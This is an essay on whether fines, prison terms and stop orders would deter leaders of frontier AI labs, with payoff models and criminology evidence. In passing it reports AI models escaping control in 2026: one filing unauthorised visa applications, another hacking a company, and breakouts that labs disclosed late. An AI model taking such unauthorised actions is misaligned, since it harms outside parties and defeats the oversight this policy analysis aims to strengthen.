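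But the comparison is limited because lateness is a trivial offence, the centres caught every case, and Gneezy and Rustichini thought a large enough fine would have worked. In later online survey experiments using day-care and tax-reporting scenarios, fines reduced the bad behaviour in both cases and showed little sign of weakening people's sense of obligation. Survey answers may not match what parents do, but the doubling of lateness in Haifa does not establish a general rule about fines.

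At most, Gneezy and Rustichini's day-care experiment is evidence against small fines used alone. Their formal model has two kinds of day-care owner, one who can only fine parents and one who can expel the child. Parents behave well as long as they do not know which kind they face. A regulator that could withdraw an AI model from the market would be like the owner who can expel, but it would lose part of that advantage if it punished the first serious breach with a token fine.

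### Bans that take effect too late

A penalty also has to come while the offender and the enforcers are still alive. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 post, the lawyer Katalina Hernández criticised proposals to ban AGI that define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argued that such a rule cannot trigger until the damage is done, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

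For a committed leader, the expected penalty under a ban of that kind is close to zero, because he can say he never built the forbidden system if his turns out to be safe, and no court will exist to convict him if it causes extinction. A prosecutor could try to act earlier by arguing that a system had the potential to cause extinction, but would have to prove this before the system had done any harm.

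Hernández also expected legislators to copy the EU AI Act, which prohibits selling or using certain systems but does not stop a company from building them internally. Its penalties are mainly fines, which she, like Tsetis, thought companies would absorb. She compared this to multinationals that stay just within the letter of tax law while avoiding most of the tax it was meant to collect. She had more confidence in prison sentences, which she said give people a strong incentive not to "dance around the line".

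Her remedy was to ban the steps that lead to a dangerous system, as nuclear treaties limit quantities of plutonium and the range of missiles. Her examples for AI were the ability to replicate without human help, to acquire resources on a large scale or to deceive systematically. A developer would be liable for crossing one of these lines whatever its intentions. The Sanders-Casar bill partly takes this approach by listing warning signs and limiting computing operations, though Hernández warned that companies would find ways around a limit on computing alone.

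An earlier trigger raises the chance that a penalty arrives in time, but it does not change how much the leader values the mission. In the example, he would ignore a clear limit on training as readily as a vague one if he still put the chance of prison below 20 percent. A clear limit helps because inspectors and prosecutors can push that chance above 20 percent.

### Whether the plan should depend on executives at all

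Some critics conclude that governments should not leave the decision to AI executives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, warned governments against any plan that requires Sam Altman to say yes. They did so in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their impression, from public reports and private dealings, was that the heads of the top AI companies were not the kind of "rule-abiding or honest people" with whom governments could feasibly make deals. They made a tentative exception for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom they had seen keep his word.

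This impression comes from two committed opponents of the companies, who said they would like to be wrong. Even if they are right, dishonesty is a weaker argument against sanctions than it looks. Laws carry penalties precisely because people's word cannot be relied on, and a dishonest executive who values his freedom can be deterred like anyone else. Dishonesty is a bigger problem for detection, since a company that hides its training runs is harder to catch.

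Yudkowsky and Soares also argued that no single executive matters much. If Altman tried to close OpenAI, they expected the company and Microsoft to oppose him and perhaps replace him, and if OpenAI did close, another developer would continue the work. This is a good reason not to depend on one executive's conscience, but it is a weaker objection to a law that covers every company in a country, because Altman's successor would face the same prison term. Such a law would still fail if the successor was more committed than Altman, or if the next developer was outside its jurisdiction.

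### How committed a leader has to be

The case against deterrence is strongest for leaders in the last rows of the table, but there is little reason to assume that many executives belong there. Sykes and Matza doubted that even delinquents often reject the law's values completely. A leader can say that his lab must win without sacrificing anything, but giving up 20 years of freedom for 5 points would be a remarkable sacrifice. The experience of people who have broken the law out of conviction is a better guide than the formula to how many leaders would make it.

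A sanction can also damage the mission itself. The more a leader cares about the mission, the more he would lose if a prison sentence removed him from the lab or an order took away the lab's model.

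## The case that penalties work by restraining rivals

An executive who races because he fears a worse actor will win has much less reason to do so if the law also stops that actor. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both made similar arguments. On this view, a sanction works mainly by assuring each executive that his rivals must obey too, so he obeys even if the penalty does not frighten him.

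The argument is stronger for conditional racers, who race only because their rivals do, than for unconditional racers, who would race even if every rival held back.

### When a leader would hold back

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or to hold, where holding means developing AI only as fast as the safety rules allow. The table lists invented scores for each outcome from one leader's point of view.

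| Outcome | Conditional racer | Unconditional racer |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs hold | 4 | 4 |
| He races and the rival holds | 3 | 5 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 2 |
| He holds and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The two leaders disagree only about whether to race when the other lab holds. The conditional racer would rather both labs hold, perhaps because he thinks racing is dangerous, while the unconditional racer would rather take the lead.

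Write q for the chance, in the leader's own estimate, that his rival will hold. If the conditional racer holds, he can expect 4q. If he races, he can expect 3q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + q. He therefore holds if

4q > 2 + q

which requires q to exceed two thirds. At 60 percent, holding is worth 2.4 to him and racing 2.6, so he races, although he would prefer that nobody did. For the unconditional racer, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q, which is greater than 4q at any value of q. He races even if he is certain that the rival will hold.

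An expected penalty lowers the value of racing by d, so the conditional racer holds if d > 2 − 3q, and the unconditional racer holds if d > 2 − q.

| Chance that the rival holds | Penalty that stops the conditional racer | Penalty that stops the unconditional racer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | above 2 | above 2 |
| 25% | above 1.25 | above 1.75 |
| 50% | above 0.5 | above 1.5 |
| 75% | none needed | above 1.25 |
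| 100% | none needed | above 1 |

Tan's players assume that a rival will deploy if they wait, so they are in the top row, where the penalty alone has to deter them. In the lower rows, deterring the conditional racer takes a much smaller threat than deterring the unconditional one.

A penalty also affects the rival, and so changes q, a leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will hold. Suppose the penalty, d, is 1.5. If each leader is sure that the other will race, both race, because stopping them would take a penalty above 2. But the conditional racer holds once he puts q above one sixth, and the unconditional racer holds once he puts it above one half. The same law could leave both labs holding or both racing, depending on what each expects of the other. Inspectors inside a rival's lab could therefore do as much good as a heavier sentence.

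A leader with more rivals needs more confidence in each of them. Suppose a conditional racer has five rivals and treats a race by any one of them as a race by all. If each is 90 percent likely to hold, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold is only 59 percent, so he races. He holds only if each rival is more than about 92 percent likely to hold.

### The essays of 30 November 2026

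Amodei also concluded that voluntary promises are not enough. He warned that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if every other lab operated safely, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). He welcomed the White House Accord, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), but wants Congress to make such commitments compulsory.

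Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
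- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside inspectors would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic now observes a 14-day wait of its own.
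- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block any company from training or using a model that crossed one without the required safeguards. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), this power would not depend on an imminent risk.

The main sanction in this plan is a stop order. A fine or a prison term raises d but leaves the choice to the rival's leader, whereas an effective stop order removes that choice, so q rises even if he is a committed leader. This works only if inspectors learn of the training run in time, which is why the plan includes embedded evaluators. The government would still need a penalty for a company that ignored the order.

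Amodei himself is less clearly a conditional racer. He wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about rivals. A commentary on the blog thezvi urged him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that covered all the relevant parties. If he would not, then what rivals do affects how fast he wants to develop AI but not whether he wants to continue.

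Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They described the conditional racer's problem, writing that OpenAI makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They argued that with shared standards, labs would no longer fall behind for being cautious.

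Altman and Brockman did not say how a lab could trust its rivals to follow those standards. They named no law, regulator or consequence for a breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also noted this gap. Altman and Brockman's plan leaves d at zero in the payoff table, so the outcome depends entirely on q.

OpenAI's preferred measure of capability would do little to raise q for now. It relies partly on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and a rival that distrusted the company would have no more reason to hold back.

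Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The request implies that these tools do not yet exist, at least in a form the signatories would rely on.

### Developers outside the law

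An American statute gives no assurance that a Chinese lab will hold back, so it is least useful against the rival Amodei worries about most. Hot Air argued that Chinese companies would never admit Western auditors. China's foreign ministry had also dismissed his September call for a slowdown as fearmongering.

Amodei proposes slowing Chinese labs by other means. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, guard model weights, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI back three export-control bills, which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China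 for 18 months. Lawmakers were trying to attach the bills to defence legislation that must pass before the end of 2026.

Export controls can make a Chinese lab's racing less dangerous, though they do not make the lab more willing to hold. In the payoff table, they would raise the score for holding while the rival races. If that score rises from 0 to 1, the conditional racer holds once q exceeds a half, rather than two thirds. If he is certain that the Chinese lab will race, the score has to rise above 2, which means the controls must weaken the rival so much that he is better off holding than racing it.

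Whether American labs can slow down without falling behind also depends on the size of their lead over Chinese models, which Amodei said is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under his speed limit, a company that trained two significantly better models a year would wait 120 to 180 days a year in total. If that delayed its progress by the full amount and Chinese labs did not slow down, the lead would disappear in one to three years. The actual delay should be smaller, because the company could keep using older models for research during each wait. But Hot Air pointed out that Chinese developers may find other sources of computing power, which would shrink the lead faster.

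An agreement with China would be better than a handicap. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounted how Amodei ranked possible agreements from most to least feasible: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; common testing before release; and a shared speed limit on self-improving AI. The speed limit would do the most to reassure a conditional racer.

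Domestic rules can still help, because each lab's closest rivals are other American companies. Amodei says the leading ones are rarely more than a few months apart. A federal law would reassure a lab leader who mainly fears another American lab, but would do very little to reassure one who mainly fears China.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is an industry's control over the officials who regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple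 rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone.

Sacks renewed his criticism after Amodei's September essay. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduced, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said that they faced heavy product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, so caution was good business. He added that if they refused to slow down without the rules they favoured, he would regard their campaign as a bid for regulatory capture.

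If OpenAI and Anthropic were alone at the frontier and both led by conditional racers, each would need to trust only one rival, and a verified agreement could be enough. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. But Google, which Sacks left out, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A conditional racer who slowed down with one rival would still have to worry about the others.

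The economic version of the charge is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $20 million audit takes 0.4 percent of revenue from a company that earns $5 billion a year and 20 percent from one that earns $100 million. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does. Townhall therefore saw a motive in the September essay's demand for audits and its silence about product liability. Amodei partly answered this in his November essay, writing that a federal law should not weaken existing liability and that obeying it should not shield a company from claims.

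Congress can also exempt small companies from the fixed costs. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain licensed verifiers, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A company far from the frontier cannot overtake anyone soon, so exempting it barely reduces the leaders' assurance that they won't be overtaken.

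Hot Air raised a more specific problem with Anthropic's lobbying. Draft legislation the company circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. This definition would cover many companies that pose no threat to the leaders. But the threshold alone is poor evidence of regulatory capture, because the Sanders-Casar bill, which would hurt Anthropic badly, uses it too.

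Capture would also weaken the assurance. Sacks said that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If Google or Meta shared that suspicion, a clean report on Anthropic would not convince them that it was holding back. Amodei's plan also allows government evaluators, whom rivals might trust more.

### Professing restraint costs nothing

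An unconditional racer has good reason to sound like a conditional one. He scores 2 if both labs race, but 5 if he persuades his rival to hold while he races on. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced a post in which Altman wrote that limits on superintelligence are "not a natural position for me to be excited about". Someone who had reluctantly come to support limits might write that, and so might someone who wanted only his competitors to slow down.

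Even sincere support for a binding law does not show which of the two types a leader is. Both types score 4 when everyone holds and 2 when everyone races, so both should welcome a law that really stops everyone, though the unconditional racer would also like a loophole for himself. Leaders' attitudes to enforcement against their own labs are therefore more revealing, especially their attitudes to inspectors with full access and to stop orders that officials could use before a disaster was imminent.

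Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, suggested writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes, as a test of whether Anthropic would publicly support it. Common Dreams (2026) reported that he predicted it would not, based on the company's lobbying, but said he would love to be wrong.

Legislators can set a penalty without first knowing a leader's motive. Once leaders are sure that every rival will hold back, a conditional racer needs no penalty and an unconditional racer needs one above 1. A legislature could apply the penalty needed for the unconditional racer to everyone. A conditional racer would obey and never incur it, so misjudging his motive would do little harm unless the heavier penalty had harmful effects of its own.

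## The case that threatening executives makes development less safe

Heavier penalties could make a lab more dangerous even if they frighten its chief executive as much as legislators hope. An executive who thinks the law has wronged him may become more willing to break it. One who fears prison may keep fewer records, leave the job to someone bolder, move the work beyond the law's reach, or let lawyers decide questions that engineers understand better.

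### Defiance theory

The criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, tried to explain why the same punishment makes some people offend less and others offend more, and has no effect on the rest. He used the word defiance for a net increase in offending that comes from "a proud, shameless reaction" to a criminal sanction. On his account, defiance requires four conditions together:

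- The offender thinks the sanction is unfair.
- He feels that it brands him as a bad person, when it should condemn only what he did.
- He has weak ties to the authority that punishes him, or to the community it represents.
- He refuses to acknowledge the shame that the sanction causes him.

Sherman expected that someone with strong ties would be deterred even by a punishment he thought unfair if he accepted the shame, and unaffected if he denied it.

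Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, ran one of the first tests of defiance theory as a whole. They used records and interviews from a study of men born in Philadelphia in 1945, and selected 212 who had had at least one contact with the police. The interviews covered how the police treated each man at his first contact, and the researchers examined who had further contacts.

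| How the man saw his first police contact | Men | Had further contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 109 | 52% |
| Unfair, strong ties | 57 | 61% |
| Unfair or stigmatizing, weak ties, accepted the shame | 34 | 79% |
| Unfair or stigmatizing, weak ties, denied the shame | 12 | 67% |

Sherman's theory predicts the highest rate among men who denied the shame, but the rate was higher among men who accepted it. They were also the only group significantly more likely to continue than the men who thought their treatment fair, after the researchers adjusted for race, IQ, age at first contact and earlier misbehaviour. The bottom row has only twelve men, too few to support a conclusion. The measures were also crude. Men counted as having strong ties if they had finished high school, and as denying shame if they said they had feared nothing after the contact.

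The men with strong ties to society are the most relevant comparison for executives. Those who thought the police had treated them unfairly were not significantly more likely to continue offending than those who did not. The head of an AI company has far more to lose by falling out with society than a high-school graduate did in 1960s Philadelphia.

### How well AI leaders fit the theory

An AI leader could easily see a prison sentence as unfair. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion column, compared the Hawley-Murphy bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. Hasnas (2019) argued that punishing a company necessarily punishes innocent people for others' wrongdoing, and also criticised blaming executives for employees' offences in which they played no part. An executive on trial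 for what an AI agent did without orders could make the same complaint.

But Amodei and Altman have both asked for limits on their own industry, which makes it harder for them to call every limit unfair. They could still object to particular sanctions. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government halt a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for a broader power.

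The threats would likely also stigmatize executives. Sanders's office compared the proposed prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and Baker compared AI leaders to drunk drivers. A leader who believes he is protecting humanity would probably take these comparisons as an attack on his character, and would see nothing to be ashamed of.

Sherman's theory fits AI executives least well on social ties, because many of theirs are strong. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so its leaders now depend on public investors as well as on customers and officials. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)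 reported. As long as such ties hold, the theory predicts that an unfair punishment would have no effect on a leader who denied the shame. That would weaken the case for prison terms, but it would not be a backfire. The ties could weaken, though, since a leader on good terms with the Trump administration may feel much less loyalty to the next Congress, or to a state prosecutor who is suing him.

Sherman's theory also concerns people the authorities have already punished, whereas the bills before Congress are so far only threats. Bouffard and Piquero cite evidence closer to this case, a 1996 study by Paternoster and Simpson of people's intentions to commit corporate crime. Participants saw the chance to challenge a law they thought unfair as a benefit of breaking it. In Becker's terms, a law that seems unfair adds to the gain from the offence.

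Research on managers gives some support to both sides. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite 1994), a study of 410 Australian nursing homes inspected between 1988 and 1990, found partial support for the idea that heads of small organisations comply better when they think detection is likely. In a separate analysis of Australian nursing homes, compliance fell after visits from inspectors with a stigmatising attitude and rose after visits from inspectors who condemned the breach but not the people responsible. Managers can therefore react badly to enforcement, but this second analysis examined inspectors' behaviour, and no one in it faced prison.

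Braithwaite (2018) called deterrence a weak strategy, to be used after better ones have failed, and warned that threats sometimes make crime more likely. He added that a punishment that fails to deter one offender may still slightly strengthen the deterrence of others. A few defiant burglars among thousands hardly matter, but there are perhaps half a dozen frontier labs, and a single defiant leader could persuade executives who race only if others do that holding back is pointless.

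### Incidents that nobody reports

The best-documented side effect of prosecution is that people report fewer safety problems, and the evidence comes from aviation. In 1998, the control tower at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport gave wrong instructions, and a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned its take-off in poor visibility when its pilots saw another aircraft. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, safety reports at LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, "tumbled" after courts convicted three controllers in 2002. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) mentions two convicted controllers and adds that the court imposed no punishment. If so, the convictions alone were enough to discourage reporting.

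Neither account gives a figure for the fall. *Just Culture Application in the Netherlands' Aviation domain and LVNL* describes the case as one of the few reported examples among air traffic control organisations, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Safety officials still believed the rule, and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, said that unwarranted prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture with few reports and little improvement, according to Moxon in Flight Global.

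Written records can be used against the people they describe. According to SKYbrary, a Swiss prosecutor used a published accident investigation report to charge an air traffic controller in 2014. A court acquitted the controller in 2016, but a higher court found negligence in 2018, which led to another appeal. An AI executive who knew of this case might ask staff to investigate less or to put less in writing.

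*Beyond Training* (2026) cites the scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who argued that incident reporting under the EU AI Act would improve if regulators separated it from liability and gave investigations to an independent body, as aviation does. The paper warns that otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

Suppose a chief executive learns that one of her models has broken into an outside system. She thinks that reporting it carries a 20 percent chance of a five-year sentence, or one year of expected prison time. She thinks that hiding it carries a 5 percent chance of being caught and sentenced to eight years, with the longer sentence due to the cover-up. Her expected prison time is then about five months, so she hides it. Doubling both sentences gives her more reason to hide it, because expected prison time rises to two years if she reports it and to just under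 ten months if she doesn't.

A safe harbour, which reduces or removes penalties for those who come forward, makes reporting her better option. If prompt disclosure cuts her chance of prison to 2 percent, her expected prison time from reporting is about five weeks. Better detection can do the same without any protection. If the chance of discovery rises to 15 percent, her expected prison time from hiding the break-in is 1.2 years, so she is again better off reporting.

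But the safe harbour also gives her less reason to prevent another break-in, because it cuts her expected penalty for this one from five months to five weeks. The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits this problem by protecting a company only if it finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and fixes it, and by excluding certain serious or bad-faith cases.

People can also be protected while being required to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the people who report, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act. The regulation also requires authorities to remove identifying details. That would be harder in AI, because only a handful of companies could be the source of a report about a frontier model.

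The Trump administration has moved from threats towards protection. In October its new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that this followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had filed 20 unauthorised visa applications. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

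By its meeting on 12 November, Trump's AI task force was urging agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, because the old approach might discourage companies from sharing information. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributed this to Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed official. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* covers the same meeting but mentions protection only for critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies, so it is unclear how much AI labs would benefit.

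However, AI companies were slow to report incidents even though no law specifically threatened their executives with prison. CNA says that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Some delays happened because companies did not know about the incidents, as with the three intrusions that Anthropic had not noticed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* also identifies the need to protect commercial secrets as a cause of under-reporting. Dropping the threat of prison would therefore remove only one of the reasons companies stay silent.

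The Dutch case supports protecting staff, but it does not show that executives need the same protection. LVNL was angry that prosecutors had pursued its employees and thought they should have prosecuted the organisation instead. Following that reasoning, a law could protect engineers who report incidents while leaving the company and its leaders open to prosecution. Frightened leaders might then pressure engineers to keep quiet, so reports also need a route that bypasses the chief executive. Anthropic's draft bill includes one, requiring outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

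### Who would take the job

Harsh personal liability could also change who runs a lab. Suppose two candidates each value the job as much as a year of freedom. The cautious one thinks that even if she is careful, there is a 10 percent chance that a model will do serious damage and a court will sentence her to 20 years in prison. Her expected loss is two years, so she declines. The bolder one puts the risk at 2 percent, an expected loss of about five months, and accepts.

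The problem comes mainly from rules that can punish careful people. If a prosecutor had to prove that the executive knowingly or recklessly broke a rule, the cautious candidate's risk might fall to 1 percent, and she would take the job. The risk would stay high for someone who planned to skip safety tests. Dutch prosecutors follow a similar policy, bringing cases against airlines, air traffic control and their staff only when someone acted with intent or gross negligence, according to *Criminal Cases in Commercial Air Transport*. That policy rests on trust in organisations that have comprehensive safety systems and notify prosecutors of serious incidents. AI companies that disclose breakouts months late have a weaker claim to that trust.

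By this standard, the Hawley-Murphy bill's "reason to know" test for developers is risky. A careful executive might also doubt that a jury would distinguish bad luck from recklessness. According to a paper published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site, people increasingly and wrongly assume that every accident results from a blameworthy error, because they interpret events already knowing the outcome.

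Threatening executives with prison could drive cautious ones out of AI labs, much as doctors say malpractice suits drive careful physicians out of risky specialties. The effect could be larger in AI, because doctors can insure themselves against damages but an executive cannot insure against prison. No court has yet imprisoned the head of a frontier lab, so nobody can observe who would replace one. Cautious people already leave AI labs without any threat of prison, as Jacob Coxon did in September. The decade-long industry ban that the Sanders-Casar bill provides for some offenders would work in the other direction, by removing people who had already broken the rules.

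### Moving the work or sheltering it

A RedState column argues that heavy liability would have a "chilling effect" on American AI during a race with China. Several Republican senators share this worry, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must not fall behind. The chilling effect is a prediction, and the column names no lab that has cut back or moved.

A frontier lab's data centres, chips and staff are hard to relocate. A company that moved would still want American and European customers, and a government can apply its rules to anything sold in its market. Prison is easier to escape than a sales ban, because a court needs the executive to be in the country or a treaty to bring him back. The possibility of relocation is therefore a stronger objection to prison terms than to stop orders enforced by loss of market access.

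A lab could also seek protection from its own government. A Justice Department memorandum dated 13 October created a task force to coordinate AI cases, with the aim of safeguarding American leadership. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should notify the task force before bringing charges in an AI case if it asks them to. That could let Washington discourage a case against an American lab, or it could simply keep two offices from duplicating work. Bracewell thinks the effect remains to be seen.

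Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would move much of the company's oversight from the states to one federal department. Baker Botts traces the bill to a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, before Sanders and Hawley announced their criminal penalties, so the threat of those penalties cannot have been the bill's original cause.

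A commenter on *We should push for no fault liability*, a LessWrong post, predicted that anyone deploying AI under criminal liability would set up a company to absorb it. Such a shell company would be much less useful to a frontier lab than to a smaller operator, because a lab's spending is too large to hide. Braithwaite (2022) proposes an approach that covers both cases in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*. He would hold everyone responsible to account, including executives, parts of companies, auditors and firms up or down the supply chain, and use only as much punishment as is needed. A shell company could then shield few people, and lighter punishment would give its owners less reason to create one.

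### Lawyers in place of engineers

Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order tests that protect them in court more than they help the patient, known as defensive medicine. AI executives could do the same by commissioning evaluations that look thorough to a jury, or by having lawyers edit engineers' accounts of a failure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes a related trade-off in incident reports. To protect privacy, it recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use broad categories, which inevitably omit details an engineer might need. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, for researchers reproducing a failure, and for courts.

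Lawyers gain more power when a rule is vague. The Hawley-Murphy bill would require "reasonable safeguards", and only a court can finally decide what is reasonable, so a company's lawyers would want the last word on each safeguard. If the rule were instead a limit on computing operations, an engineer could tell whether a training run exceeded it without asking a lawyer.

Compliance work can increase without reducing engineering. Amodei says that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving its models to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News. This is the company's own account, and the company made the change without any threat of prison.

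Engineers sometimes cannot do safety work until the law protects them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that monitor their networks for attacks, because that monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules. CNA reports that industry regards the Act as central to collective defence. It was due to expire in December 2026, just as the task force was asking companies to share more.

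## What AI leaders say about racing and how they have acted under legal risk

How much sanctions can achieve depends on whether the people who run frontier labs are conditional racers, unconditional racers or committed leaders. The evidence is what they have said about racing, how their companies behaved after the 2026 breakouts, and what they have asked legislators to change.

### Claims about racing

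On 25 May 2015, several months before he and Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he added, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same message, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and give its staff "startup-like compensation".

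Altman's argument in his email to Musk depends on AI being inevitable and on Google being ahead, so a ban that really bound everyone, including Google, would have undercut it. The email also supports the advocates who expect leaders to have mixed motives, since the mission and the pay appear in the same proposal. It is better evidence than a public essay because Altman was not writing for legislators. But he was pitching an idea to Musk, a rich potential backer, and had reason to choose an argument Musk would like.

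Anthropic makes a similar argument. It calls its decision to build AI a "calculated bet", including in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company says, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than less careful developers. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted the passage and dismissed it, pointing to Anthropic's work with the Defense Department and the software company Palantir. In principle, the bet would no longer be justified if no less careful developer were close to the frontier. However, Anthropic itself judges which developers are careful, and it has an interest in finding one that is not.

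Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a claim with no such condition in a podcast interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*, published on 18 September 2025. According to Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, he said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He meant the risk of being too slow to reach superintelligence.

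Most of that money belongs to other shareholders, so the remark shows only what Zuckerberg would risk on Meta's behalf. Still, $200 billion is 200,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. A company with an annual turnover of $200 billion, roughly Meta's size, would face a maximum European fine of $6 billion, or 3 percent of the sum he was prepared to lose. Fines of that size would be unlikely to change such a decision. The threat of prison might, but he was not discussing that risk.

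Zuckerberg later gave a reason that does concern rivals, calling concentration the biggest AI risk in an essay that came days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). In September 2026 he called it "quite dangerous" for labs to hold back advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. A law that stopped labs from selling powerful models but let them use those models internally might therefore worry him, even if it reassured other leaders, because he would see it as creating the concentration he fears.

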